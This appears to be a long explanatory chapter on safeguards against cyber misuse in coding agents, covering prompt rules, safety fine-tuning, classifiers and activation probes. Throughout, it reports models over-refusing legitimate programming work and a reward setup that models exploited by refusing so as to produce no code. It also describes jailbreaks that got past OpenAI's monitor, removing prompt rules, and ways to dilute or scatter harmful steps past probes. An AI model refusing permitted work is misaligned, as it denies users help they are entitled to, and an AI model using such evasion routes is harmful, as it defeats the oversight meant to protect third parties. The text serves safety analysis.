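Wu and colleagues measured over-refusal, meaning a model's own refusal of legitimate requests, on 731 task descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary software engineering. They counted only refusals on safety grounds. With proactive rules, the six models refused an average of 0.11% to 0.14% of tasks, depending on how many types of attack each document covered. GPT-oss-120B had the highest rate, at 0.68%, or five of the 731 tasks. Llama Guard 3 and the other four defences in the comparison refused none, though zero refusals in a sample doesn't prove a rate of zero.

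Reactive rules did worse. Their highest average refusal rate was 1.49%, for the documents that each covered a group of related attacks. One of those documents made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks (about 119), while the proactive document for the same group made it refuse 0.27% (two tasks). Four of the six models never refused a task on safety grounds under any of the documents, so an average across models can hide a serious problem in one of them.

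Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the rules are. Proactive rules usually name command patterns that don't occur in ordinary tasks, while reactive rules describe broader signals that harmless tasks often share. The group behind the 16.3% figure supports this explanation, because it covers faulty cryptography, authentication and input validation. Programmers work on all three for legitimate reasons, and the password check in the lockout request belongs to that group.

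The low figures for proactive rules are encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. Each model gave a single response to a task description, without opening files, running commands or coming across anything unexpected halfway through. If the task described a login bug, a proactive rule about log folders would probably have no effect until the agent tried to read the logs. Claude Code's malware reminder also took effect only after the agent read a file, so a test like this would have missed the refusals it caused.

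The test also didn't measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks. This matters because the rules sometimes stopped attacks without any refusal. With the reactive document for all 27 types, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the attacks, but the share that succeeded was just 7.4%, compared with about two-thirds without the defence. In nearly all the other cases, the model tried to carry out the attack and failed. The rules might disrupt ordinary work in the same way, and a count of refusals would not show it.

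### Changing a rule and relying on it

A company can change a prompt rule much faster than it can retrain a model. Anthropic removed the malware reminder within days of the Hacker News complaint, although earlier reports may have prompted the change. Wu and colleagues estimate that writing one of their security documents costs $0.10 to $0.50. Companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it can also use prompt rules.

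The effects of a prompt change are harder to predict. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an edit to Claude Code's prompt, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt its coding quality, and that it had reversed the edit on 20 April. The edit was one of several changes that together looked to users like a general decline. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own use and tests.

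Perhaps for this reason, some rules have a formal owner. Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's source, includes the instruction on which security work is acceptable and which is harmful. A comment above it warns programmers not to change the text without a review by Anthropic's Safeguards team.

Another advantage of written rules is that people can read them. Users worked out why harmless edits were failing by finding the reminder and seeing what was wrong with its wording. They could not have done that with a behavior the model had learned in training. But finding the text takes some effort. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) lists more than 500 pieces of prompt text extracted from a June version of the program, including the instructions for auto mode's classifier. Claude Code adds many of them only in certain circumstances, and Piebald's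 record of changes covers 216 versions. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for its Claude chat app, but the programmer Simon Willison found in September 2026 that important parts were missing from the published text.

People who can find a rule on their own computer can also delete it. Piebald offers a tool that lets users rewrite individual pieces of Claude Code's prompt, and a commenter on Hacker News suggested filtering out the malware reminder before it reached the model. Both are reasonable responses to a rule that blocks legitimate work, but someone who wants help with malware can use them too. Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change the system prompt, which is realistic for a service on a company's servers but much less so for a program on the attacker's laptop.

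Even when nobody can delete the rule, the model may not follow it. Wu and colleagues repeated their attacks inside a fictional scenario, with a persona for the model and instructions that discouraged refusal. The success rate rose from 40.1% to 47.8% with the reactive document for all types, and from 43.6% to 51.5% with the proactive one. Llama Guard 3's rate rose only from 42.7% to 43.2%. Wu and colleagues recommend that companies needing stronger guarantees also check the agent's actions before they run.

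## Training the model to separate legitimate from harmful work

Someone who runs a coding agent on a laptop can delete a rule from its prompt. Companies therefore also fine-tune the model to decide which uses are permitted, which means they continue training a finished language model on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. Users can't remove what the model learned this way if it stays on the company's servers.

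### How a written policy becomes behaviour

Training starts with a written policy on what the model should help with, what it should refuse and what falls in between. The company then gathers examples of both acceptable and harmful requests, some from real use and some generated by another model.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make good responses to a set of example requests more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI produces these responses. A model receives each request together with the relevant part of the policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the request and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, so that the model learns the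 rule in its weights instead of reading it in the prompt.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring criteria matter a great deal, because if the grader gives points only for refusing harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

### Why harmful examples alone teach the wrong lesson

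Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and 300 of them contain the word "exploit". In this data, the word and a harmful purpose both predict a refusal every time, but the word is easier to detect, and training doesn't penalize the model for relying on it. If the company adds 300 legitimate requests that contain "exploit", each paired with a helpful answer, the word predicts a refusal only half the time, so the model has to rely on something else.

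The invented pairs below show the kind of contrast that helps in training. Device drivers and some of the best-hidden malware both run in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

| Word | Request to refuse | Request to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | "Write a kernel module that hides my program from the computer's owner." | "Write a kernel module that reads our temperature sensor." |
| Exploit | "Make this exploit spread from one machine to the next." | "Add a regression test for the exploit we patched last week." |
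| Password | "Try these 10,000 passwords on this company's login page." | "Write a test that submits forty wrong passwords to our test server." |

A few pairs aren't enough, because the model could learn another shortcut, such as refusing any request that contains "hides" or "spread". Legitimate programs also hide windows and spread work across machines, so the training data has to include those uses.

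### The first Codex models

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card*, published in May 2025 with the first cloud version of Codex, describes an early attempt to train a model to help with legitimate work and refuse harmful work. The model, codex-1, was a version of o3 tuned for software engineering. Some of the training for ChatGPT carried over. For example, OpenAI had already taught its models not to help people make illegal drugs, so they also refused to build a website for selling the drugs. For malware, the company wrote a more detailed policy and new training data.

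OpenAI warned that protection against malware could get in the way of legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as low-level kernel engineering. To cover both malware and legitimate work, it generated artificial prompts, code snippets and environment configurations. The code and environments matter because a request for an agent to "finish this function" may be harmless or harmful depending on the file. OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse some high-risk requests, to give only background or defensive information for others, and to handle dual-use work without excessive refusal or hedging.

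The published results measure only how often the models refused harmful requests. Codex-1 refused 97% of the requests in a large artificial malware test and 98% in a smaller set written by OpenAI's policy experts. Its successor, GPT-5-Codex, refused every request in the smaller set, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). A model that refused all coding requests would score 100% on both tests. Neither model's addendum reports how often kernel engineers got the help they asked for, so it is hard to tell how well the training protected legitimate work. The artificial test also included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, for which refusal isn't obviously the right response.

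### Judging the answer instead of the request

By August 2025, OpenAI had concluded that having models choose between full help and refusal was part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two requests for the same electrical figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the one that begins "Tell me how to".

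At least one of those responses must be wrong. In both cases, the model guessed the user's intent from the wording and based its response on that guess alone. Wording is an unreliable sign of intent because someone with bad intentions can learn to write like an engineer, and an engineer in a hurry may write bluntly.

The alternative is safe completion, which means giving the most helpful answer possible while leaving out the risky part. During supervised training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores helpfulness, *h*, and another scores safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

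*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The table gives invented scores for three answers to "Show me how someone could get past the lockout on our login page."

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished attack script that works on many websites | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
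| An explanation of the weakness, with a fix and a test for it | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, so a severe violation earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing the task, or by refusing with good reasons and offering relevant alternatives. If the safety grader mistakes ordinary security code for a violation, the model earns more by offering alternatives than by writing the code, so it learns to refuse legitimate requests from programmers.

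OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing along with the training method. The old policy was based on whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new one is based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Stated intent still matters, so if someone announces a plan to hurt people, the model should refuse even information it would normally give.

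Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The researchers collected four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, more than half of which were about wrongdoing. In the first pair, safe completion made responses to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on openly malicious prompts was similar. Across the experiments, the models trained with safe completion also made less severe mistakes and gave substantially more helpful responses.

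That is decent evidence for a chat assistant but weaker evidence for a coding agent, where the method may not carry over fully. A general explanation of an attack is still useful, but a script with its essential step missing doesn't run. A security engineer who needs a working demonstration to convince a supplier that a bug is real may get little from a description of the bug class.

Some later research on this kind of response does not aim to reduce refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which is not specific to code, keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive. If such a model wrongly refused a programmer's request, the programmer would get a better explanation but still no code.

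### Later Codex models

OpenAI combined the two lines of work in its later coding models. It trained GPT-5.2-Codex to give as much help as possible on security topics while refusing or toning down practical guidance for abuse, including malware, credential theft and attacks that chain several weaknesses. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI matched responses to its risk categories. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, give a safe completion for high-risk ones, and refuse or de-escalate harmful actions.

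In the online shop's case, the model would probably help fully with the script that submits forty wrong passwords to a test server. If asked for a working exploit against a well-defended system, it might explain the weakness and advise on patching it instead. It should refuse a request to steal customers' passwords from another shop. The middle category is the least certain, because elsewhere in the same document OpenAI describes training the model to complete dual-use requests and does not separate high-risk ones from low-risk ones.

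OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include scores for compliance with the security policy. "Thinking" models are the general-purpose versions.

| Model | Real user requests | Artificial requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.866 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 0.978 | 0.987 |

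In February 2026, OpenAI ranked GPT-5.3-Codex above GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly below GPT-5.2 Thinking, and reported that it was more helpful on legitimate security work. Two months earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex had shown a minimal loss of helpfulness on harmless security requests and a small loss on high-risk dual-use requests.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult and ambiguous cases, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5.2-Codex broke the policy in 8% of everyday security conversations. We can also learn very little from them about over-refusal. In the December document, OpenAI calls the measure "policy compliance rate", but in March it labels the same scores for the two older models "not unsafe". A needless refusal contains nothing unsafe, so it would presumably pass. On such a measure, a model can become much more useful to programmers while its score stays the same or drops slightly.

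For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added training "to discourage unnecessary refusals and overly caveated responses". Compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the new model scored slightly higher on real requests and slightly lower on artificial ones, so there is no sign of a large loss of safety. In its account of this training, OpenAI doesn't explain the new methods or give before-and-after refusal rates, which a programmer would most want to know.

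### PurpCode, an open recipe

OpenAI's documents on its coding models describe the aims of the training but not the proportions of legitimate and harmful examples or the exact rewards. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, published those details for a smaller model, along with the data and training code. The team, from the University of Illinois, won the defenders' side of an Amazon contest in which other university teams attacked their coding model.

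Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, was trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks and to write code without security holes when the request is legitimate. A model can fail at the second even when the user means no harm, for instance by writing a login form that lets visitors run commands on the server.

#### Rule learning

The first stage, rule learning, used about 32,000 requests. The model wrote eight responses to each, with detailed rules in its prompt. Under these rules, it had to analyse the user's intent, work through a checklist, and then either refuse or help with the safe part of the request. The rules listed allowed content as well as forbidden content, so that the model would still explain security concepts. They also included hints about mistakes a request might lead to. For example, if the user wanted to load a settings file, the hint named the loading function that can't run code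 hidden in the file.

Automatic checks then discarded bad responses. CodeGuru, an Amazon tool, scanned code for security flaws, and test cases showed whether ordinary programs worked. One language-model judge checked responses for help with attacks. Another classified answers to basic security questions as refusals, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and only appropriate answers passed. Liu and colleagues kept one passing response per request, if there was one, and fine-tuned the model on these responses with a short reminder in place of the full rules.

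#### Rewards for refusing and for helping

The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests:

- 78,000 that could lead to insecure code
- 46,000 ordinary programming problems
- 11,000 questions about security knowledge
- 8,000 requests for help with attacks

Direct requests for help with attacks made up about 6% of the total, and ordinary programming and security questions made up about 40%. The model earned no reward for refusing one of those legitimate questions.

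At first, a response earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model could exploit this in the secure-coding tasks, because a response with no code has no security holes. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward in those tasks only to responses with secure code, and 0.8 to refusals without code. They still rewarded refusals because some coding requests are malicious, and because they considered a refusal better than vulnerable code.

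The effect of the 0.8 reward for refusing depends on the model's other responses, because the training algorithm compares each response with the average for the same request. If the model writes one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The average is 0.45, so training makes the refusal more likely. If the model later writes three secure programs and one refusal, the average is 0.95, so training makes the refusal less likely. The same reward can therefore teach the model to refuse tasks it does badly and attempt those it does well. That may be sensible for code quality, but it confuses refusing a task because it is difficult with refusing it because it is forbidden.

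The example response that Liu and colleagues print shows another problem. A user asks for a Python function that sends an email and adds, "Ensure security measures are not considered." The model refuses, though someone writing a quick prototype might easily type that sentence, and the model could have written a secure function anyway.

#### What each stage changed

Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for their controlled experiments and compared it with two earlier methods for teaching secure coding, SafeCoder and ProSec. The figures are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

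| Test | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rule learning | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code free of detected flaws (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Code that is secure and works (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe responses to attack requests | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
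| Harmless general requests answered (XSTest) | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

SafeCoder looks as good as PurpCode when judged only by detected flaws and attack requests, but it properly answered barely a quarter of the harmless security requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that its safety comes largely from over-refusal. Some of those failures may have been poor answers rather than refusals, because their judge also marks irrelevant responses as failures and the model had become much worse at programming in general.

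ProSec, by contrast, answered most harmless requests but gave unsafe help with more of the attacks. PurpCode did well on both, although its large gain in flaw-free code shrank to four points when the code also had to work. It also lost about two points on MBPP+, a second set of programming problems.

The supervised stage seems riskier for legitimate users than reinforcement learning. It reduced over-refusal in the 14-billion-parameter model but made the 32-billion-parameter model refuse many more harmless security requests. After reinforcement learning, the larger model answered 92.7% of these requests, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 92.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, both current models at the time. The supervised stage was still necessary because, in an early trial, the untrained model couldn't produce good enough safety reasoning for reinforcement learning to build on.

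Even technical choices in the second stage affected refusals. The algorithm compares the rewards earned by different responses to the same request, so a request is useful only if those rewards differ. An existing method keeps drawing requests until it has enough useful ones, then discards the surplus. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the number of requests according to how many had been useful in the previous step, without discarding any surplus. Training ran 12% faster, and the model answered 97.9% of the harmless security requests instead of 93.5%. But it gave safe responses to fewer attack requests, 96.2% instead of 99.2%, on a test where most models score close to the maximum.

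The main comparisons don't vary the 0.8 reward or the share of legitimate requests, so they show that the training method works as a whole but not how much either choice contributed. The training also used only single requests, which may explain why the 32-billion-parameter model resisted 87.8% of attacks spread over several turns, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1%. This gap matters more for coding agents, which work in long sessions, than for a model that answers one question at a time.

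### Authorisation outside the conversation

Suppose 1,000 people send an agent the same message, "Check whether the lockout on this server can be bypassed," and 970 of them have the owner's permission. A model that always helps will assist the 30 who don't, while one that always refuses will turn away the 970 who do. Training can make the model help more or less often, but it can't teach the model to tell the two groups apart when their inputs are identical. Safe completion, in which the model gives only limited help, makes both mistakes less serious, but legitimate testers get less help than they would from a model that fully complied.

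The model could ask whether the user has permission, but an intruder can answer yes. In discussing GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI acknowledged that defensive and offensive work often look very similar and that technical measures alone may not be enough. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a separate monitor on top of the training and cited the value of context as a reason.

Attackers can also deliberately withhold the context. They could split a campaign into many small steps, each of which counts as low-risk dual use, which OpenAI lists as an under-studied risk. A model that has learned to help fully with low-risk work would help with every step, and it could not connect steps that arrive in separate sessions.

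Training can still teach a model to use information that someone else supplies. OpenAI did this for the related decision of when an agent that operates a computer should ask for confirmation. Earlier models had learned one fixed policy, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a policy given in its instructions, which the company can change quickly and developers can adapt to their products. A company could supply authorisation in a similar way, perhaps as a note that it has verified the user's right to test a particular server, though the model would then be relying on whoever did the checking.

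## Separate classifiers that screen requests for cyber misuse

A coding agent's model both decides whether a request is allowed and carries it out, so a prompt that misleads the model can get it to write harmful code. To guard against this, companies run separate classifiers that examine the conversation and can block a response the agent would otherwise give. A company can retrain a classifier or make it stricter without changing the agent's model.

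### The two stages of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. In the company's risk framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but couldn't rule it out after testing, so it added a two-stage monitor.

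The first stage is a fast classifier that determines only whether content concerns cybersecurity. If a developer asks the agent to centre a button, the check should end at this stage. Content about cybersecurity goes on to the second stage, where a model that reasons before it answers classifies the content as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use, a harmful action or none of these.

The script that submits forty wrong passwords to the online shop's test server concerns authentication, so the first stage should pass it to the second, which would probably label it low-risk dual use and allow it. If the developer then asked the agent to try thousands of stolen passwords on another shop's login page, the second stage should label that a harmful action. The monitor also covers the agent's tool calls and output, which helps when the user types only "now try the other address".

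Using two stages saves money. If one conversation in twenty concerned cybersecurity, the more expensive second-stage model would run on about 5% of traffic, plus whatever the first stage passed on by mistake. Content that the first stage misses never reaches the second, while a false alarm only leads to an extra check, so it makes sense for the first stage to flag broadly.

OpenAI set the classifier's threshold, the score at which it flags something, low enough to reach a recall of at least 90%. It measured recall on prompts and responses representative of real traffic, each labelled as cybersecurity or not. With 2,000 labelled cybersecurity examples, for instance, the threshold could be no higher than the 1,800th-highest score among them. The labels were synthetic, presumably produced by another model, so the 90% measures agreement with that model's labels. OpenAI doesn't report precision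 for this stage.

A flag from the second stage didn't always lead to a block. OpenAI also used flags to send some traffic to a less capable model, to track risk by account and to find cases to investigate. Logged-in users could get high-risk dual-use help by default, and had to verify their identity only if they used it often.

### What the second-stage scores mean

OpenAI tested the second stage on a deliberately difficult set of prompts and responses that cybersecurity experts had labelled. The monitor had to separate high-risk dual use and harmful actions from everything else, so flagging low-risk dual use counted as a false positive.

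| Content | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor missed 22.2% of the prompts it should have flagged, and about 63% of the flags it raised on prompts were mistakes. On responses, it missed only 11.2%, but about 76% of its flags were mistakes.

Even a correct flag doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has caught an attacker. A security engineer with the owner's permission to break into a system may need a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. That request is high-risk dual use, so the test would count flagging it as a success.

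It would also be wrong to conclude from the 24.1% precision that the monitor flags three-quarters of legitimate work. The false positive rate depends on *π*, the share of the test cases that should have been flagged:

False positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *π* ÷ (1 − *π*)

OpenAI doesn't publish *π*, the share of test prompts that should have been flagged. The false positive rate on prompts was about 15% if that share was 10%, and about 57% if it was 30%.

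OpenAI chose unusually hard cases for this test, so neither rate would describe everyday use. Some cases were successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, which probably lowered recall. Others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use, and these probably lowered precision. Most everyday requests are easier to classify, so the monitor should flag a much smaller share of legitimate work than it did here.

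Precision could still be low in everyday use, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cybersecurity conversations should be flagged. If the monitor catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, it produces 999 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work. It also treats false positives as a security problem, because they give reviewers more to read and can delay them in finding a real attacker.

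The company reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages. This presumably measures how dependably the classifiers run rather than how accurate they are, since the second stage could not have been 99.9% accurate with the scores above.

### Attempts to get past the monitor

Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours testing the second stage on earlier models between December 2025 and January 2026. The monitor was set to block both high-risk dual use and harmful actions.

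For 1,375 of those hours, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI gave them six sample prompts that should have been blocked. They submitted 21 techniques. Six worked on all the prompts, and 14 worked on at least four.

In the remaining 2,151 hours, the red teamers looked for individual prompts and responses that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They submitted 279 reports, and OpenAI accepted 132. Two experts had to agree before a report was accepted. The rejections suggest that even people who study the policy closely have trouble telling where its boundaries are, though some reports may have failed for other reasons.

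The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak required only a single user message but often took several tries. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 77.8% of the test requests OpenAI had supplied.

An attacker who needs 150 attempts may leave 149 failures in the account's history. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable partly because it can still use such failures to catch people who get past the monitor. This argument is weaker for an attacker with many accounts, and OpenAI lists banned users who return under new identities among its remaining risks.

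### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic relies even more heavily on classifiers because it offers one model in two forms. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the same underlying model powers Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards, including its classifiers, are meant to keep people outside those organisations from using these abilities.

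Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity work into four categories. The examples below are those closest to software development. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and a container is an isolated environment for running a program.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing, improving or debugging malware; hiding a program from antivirus tools; tampering with logs | Block |
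| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; escaping from a container; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
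| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; fixing simple or already identified flaws; translating code into a more secure language; analysing logs | Allow |

The prohibited category contains work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Some of this work has legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security tools, but it prohibits such requests because of the potential harm.

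Many security professionals do high-risk dual-use work as a normal part of their jobs, and a request alone doesn't show whether they have permission. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore working as intended when they block a penetration tester, even one with a signed contract.

OpenAI draws some of these boundaries differently. Anthropic classifies reverse-engineering malware as benign, while OpenAI listed it among the uses of its trusted access programme for GPT-5.3-Codex. That programme also covered testing ways to evade detection, which Anthropic prohibits for Fable 5. A security team could therefore have one job blocked by Anthropic and another restricted by OpenAI, even if both classifiers applied their own policies correctly.

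Fixing the lockout problem in the online shop's code is clearly debugging, which Anthropic intends to allow. The password-testing script is less clear, because the high-risk category includes credential attacks such as trying many passwords in a row. The shop's developer is only running a test, but a classifier that gives too much weight to the repeated wrong passwords might label it an attack.

One session can also move between categories. While looking for the faulty counter, the agent might notice that a specially written username bypasses the password check. Fixing a simple flaw is benign, but searching the repository for similar ones is dual use, even though a programmer may see all of this work as one repair.

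Where Anthropic draws the line on finding flaws also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that only Fable 5 could easily identify, but it sees a benefit in letting the model find and fix flaws that many other models can find. As competing models improve, work should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would give attackers nothing new because every scanner already detects the flaw.

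This standard is much harder to apply to an undiscovered flaw. The request "Check this file parser for bugs" might uncover a missing length check that any tool would find, or a subtle flaw that has escaped experts for years. Nobody knows how hard the flaw is to find until someone finds it. A classifier that also examines the model's answers has more information, but it still has to estimate what other models could have found.

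These classifiers don't cover some related activities, including web scraping, game cheating and online fraud without malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful. A blocked web-scraping request is therefore not evidence that the cybersecurity classifiers made an error.

### Choosing a threshold

The categories describe what a company wants to block, but the classifier typically produces a score. The company then sets the minimum score at which the system blocks a request. The table gives invented scores for ten requests, four of which the company wants to block.

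| Request | Should be blocked? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Rename this variable in the billing code." | No | 0.02 |
| "Find out why the lockout counter never resets." | No | 0.15 |
| "Fix the flaw that our scanner reported." | No | 0.30 |
| "Explain how last year's flaw in this library worked." | No | 0.35 |
| "Finish this function," in a program that steals passwords | Yes | 0.42 |
| "Submit forty wrong passwords to our test server." | No | 0.45 |
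| "List every service our public server exposes." | No | 0.55 |
| "Write a working exploit for this flaw." | Yes | 0.70 |
| "Stop antivirus tools from detecting this program." | Yes | 0.85 |
| "Encrypt their files and leave a ransom note." | Yes | 0.97 |

Different thresholds produce different errors from the same scores:

| Block at or above | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
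|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.40 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

No threshold classifies all ten requests correctly, because the password-stealing program scores lower than two of the legitimate requests. To eliminate both kinds of error, the company has to improve the scores, for example by letting the classifier examine the whole file along with "Finish this function."

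Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 blocks two more legitimate requests and no more harmful ones in this sample. It may still catch harmful requests that the sample doesn't include. For example, if an attacker reworded the antivirus request until its score fell from 0.85 to 0.35, it would be blocked at 0.25 but not at 0.40.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's decision only slightly, so with a wide margin they may unlock only low-risk work that the company was blocking as a precaution.

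A company might block requests it expects to be harmless, just as an agent should sometimes hold back from an edit the user probably wants, because one mistake can be much worse than the other. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the system should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Nearly 99 out of 100 requests just above that threshold would be legitimate.

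The calculation needs accurate probabilities, and a classifier's score of 0.01 doesn't necessarily mean a 1% chance of harm. It's even harder to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongful block hurts the programmer, while a missed attack may hurt strangers, so two people could agree on how accurate the classifier is and still disagree about the threshold.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It knew the extra false positives would frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Later in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. This classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

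Under Anthropic's definitions, blocking ordinary debugging is an error, but blocking low-risk dual-use work may be intended, because the company chose to cover much of that category with the margin. The programmer is blocked either way, but a company that counts only blocks on benign work as false positives will calculate a lower rate than a developer who also counts blocks on harmless scans of their own servers.

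The same threshold can block both debugging and low-risk security work. Anthropic expects most blocks on benign work to be a side effect of the threshold's safety margin, so narrowing that margin should reduce both kinds of block. It would also let more high-risk requests through unless the classifier improved at the same time.

### Classifiers that use the model's activations

A classifier that is a separate language model has to process the conversation from the beginning, even though the agent's model has already processed it. Activation-based classifiers, often called probes, avoid much of this repeated work by using numbers the agent's model already computed. OpenAI added such classifiers with GPT-5.6.

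A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the token and the text before it. The activations for "kernel" can therefore differ between a temperature sensor project and a program designed to hide from the computer's owner.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a learned weight and adds the results:

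*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations for one token, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from conversations labelled harmful or harmless. They then adjust the probe's weights so that harmful conversations score higher, leaving the agent's model unchanged.

With 5,000 activations per token, the probe needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion. The probe uses little enough compute to run on every token, but it can only use information that the agent's model has already represented in those activations. If the model represents a disguised request as harmless, the probe may misclassify it.

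#### Why long code is difficult

The probe produces a score for every token, but the system needs one decision about the conversation. Averaging the scores works reasonably well on short requests. Suppose 50 tokens of malware each score 5 and 50 harmless tokens each score −1. The average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. If the same 50 tokens of malware are in a repository of 100,000 tokens and the rest each score −1, the average is about −0.997, almost the same as for harmless code.

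Using the highest single score avoids this dilution but creates more false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 100-token request has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a 100,000-token request has about a 9.5% chance. A programmer could trigger more false alarms just by letting the agent read more files.

A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of text and use the highest average. A single stray token then has less effect, but a passage of malware still produces a high score. Very long stretches dilute short attacks, while very short ones leave the result sensitive to random errors. An attacker could also scatter the harmful steps across a session so that no stretch looks suspicious.

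Coding agents make these problems worse because much of their context comes from files and command output. The request about the lockout bug is one line, but the agent might open thirty files to answer it. One could contain tests that imitate an attack, and another a list of passwords the shop doesn't allow. These files can look suspicious on their own even though they protect the site. A probe trained mostly on short chat messages may have learned nothing about such files.

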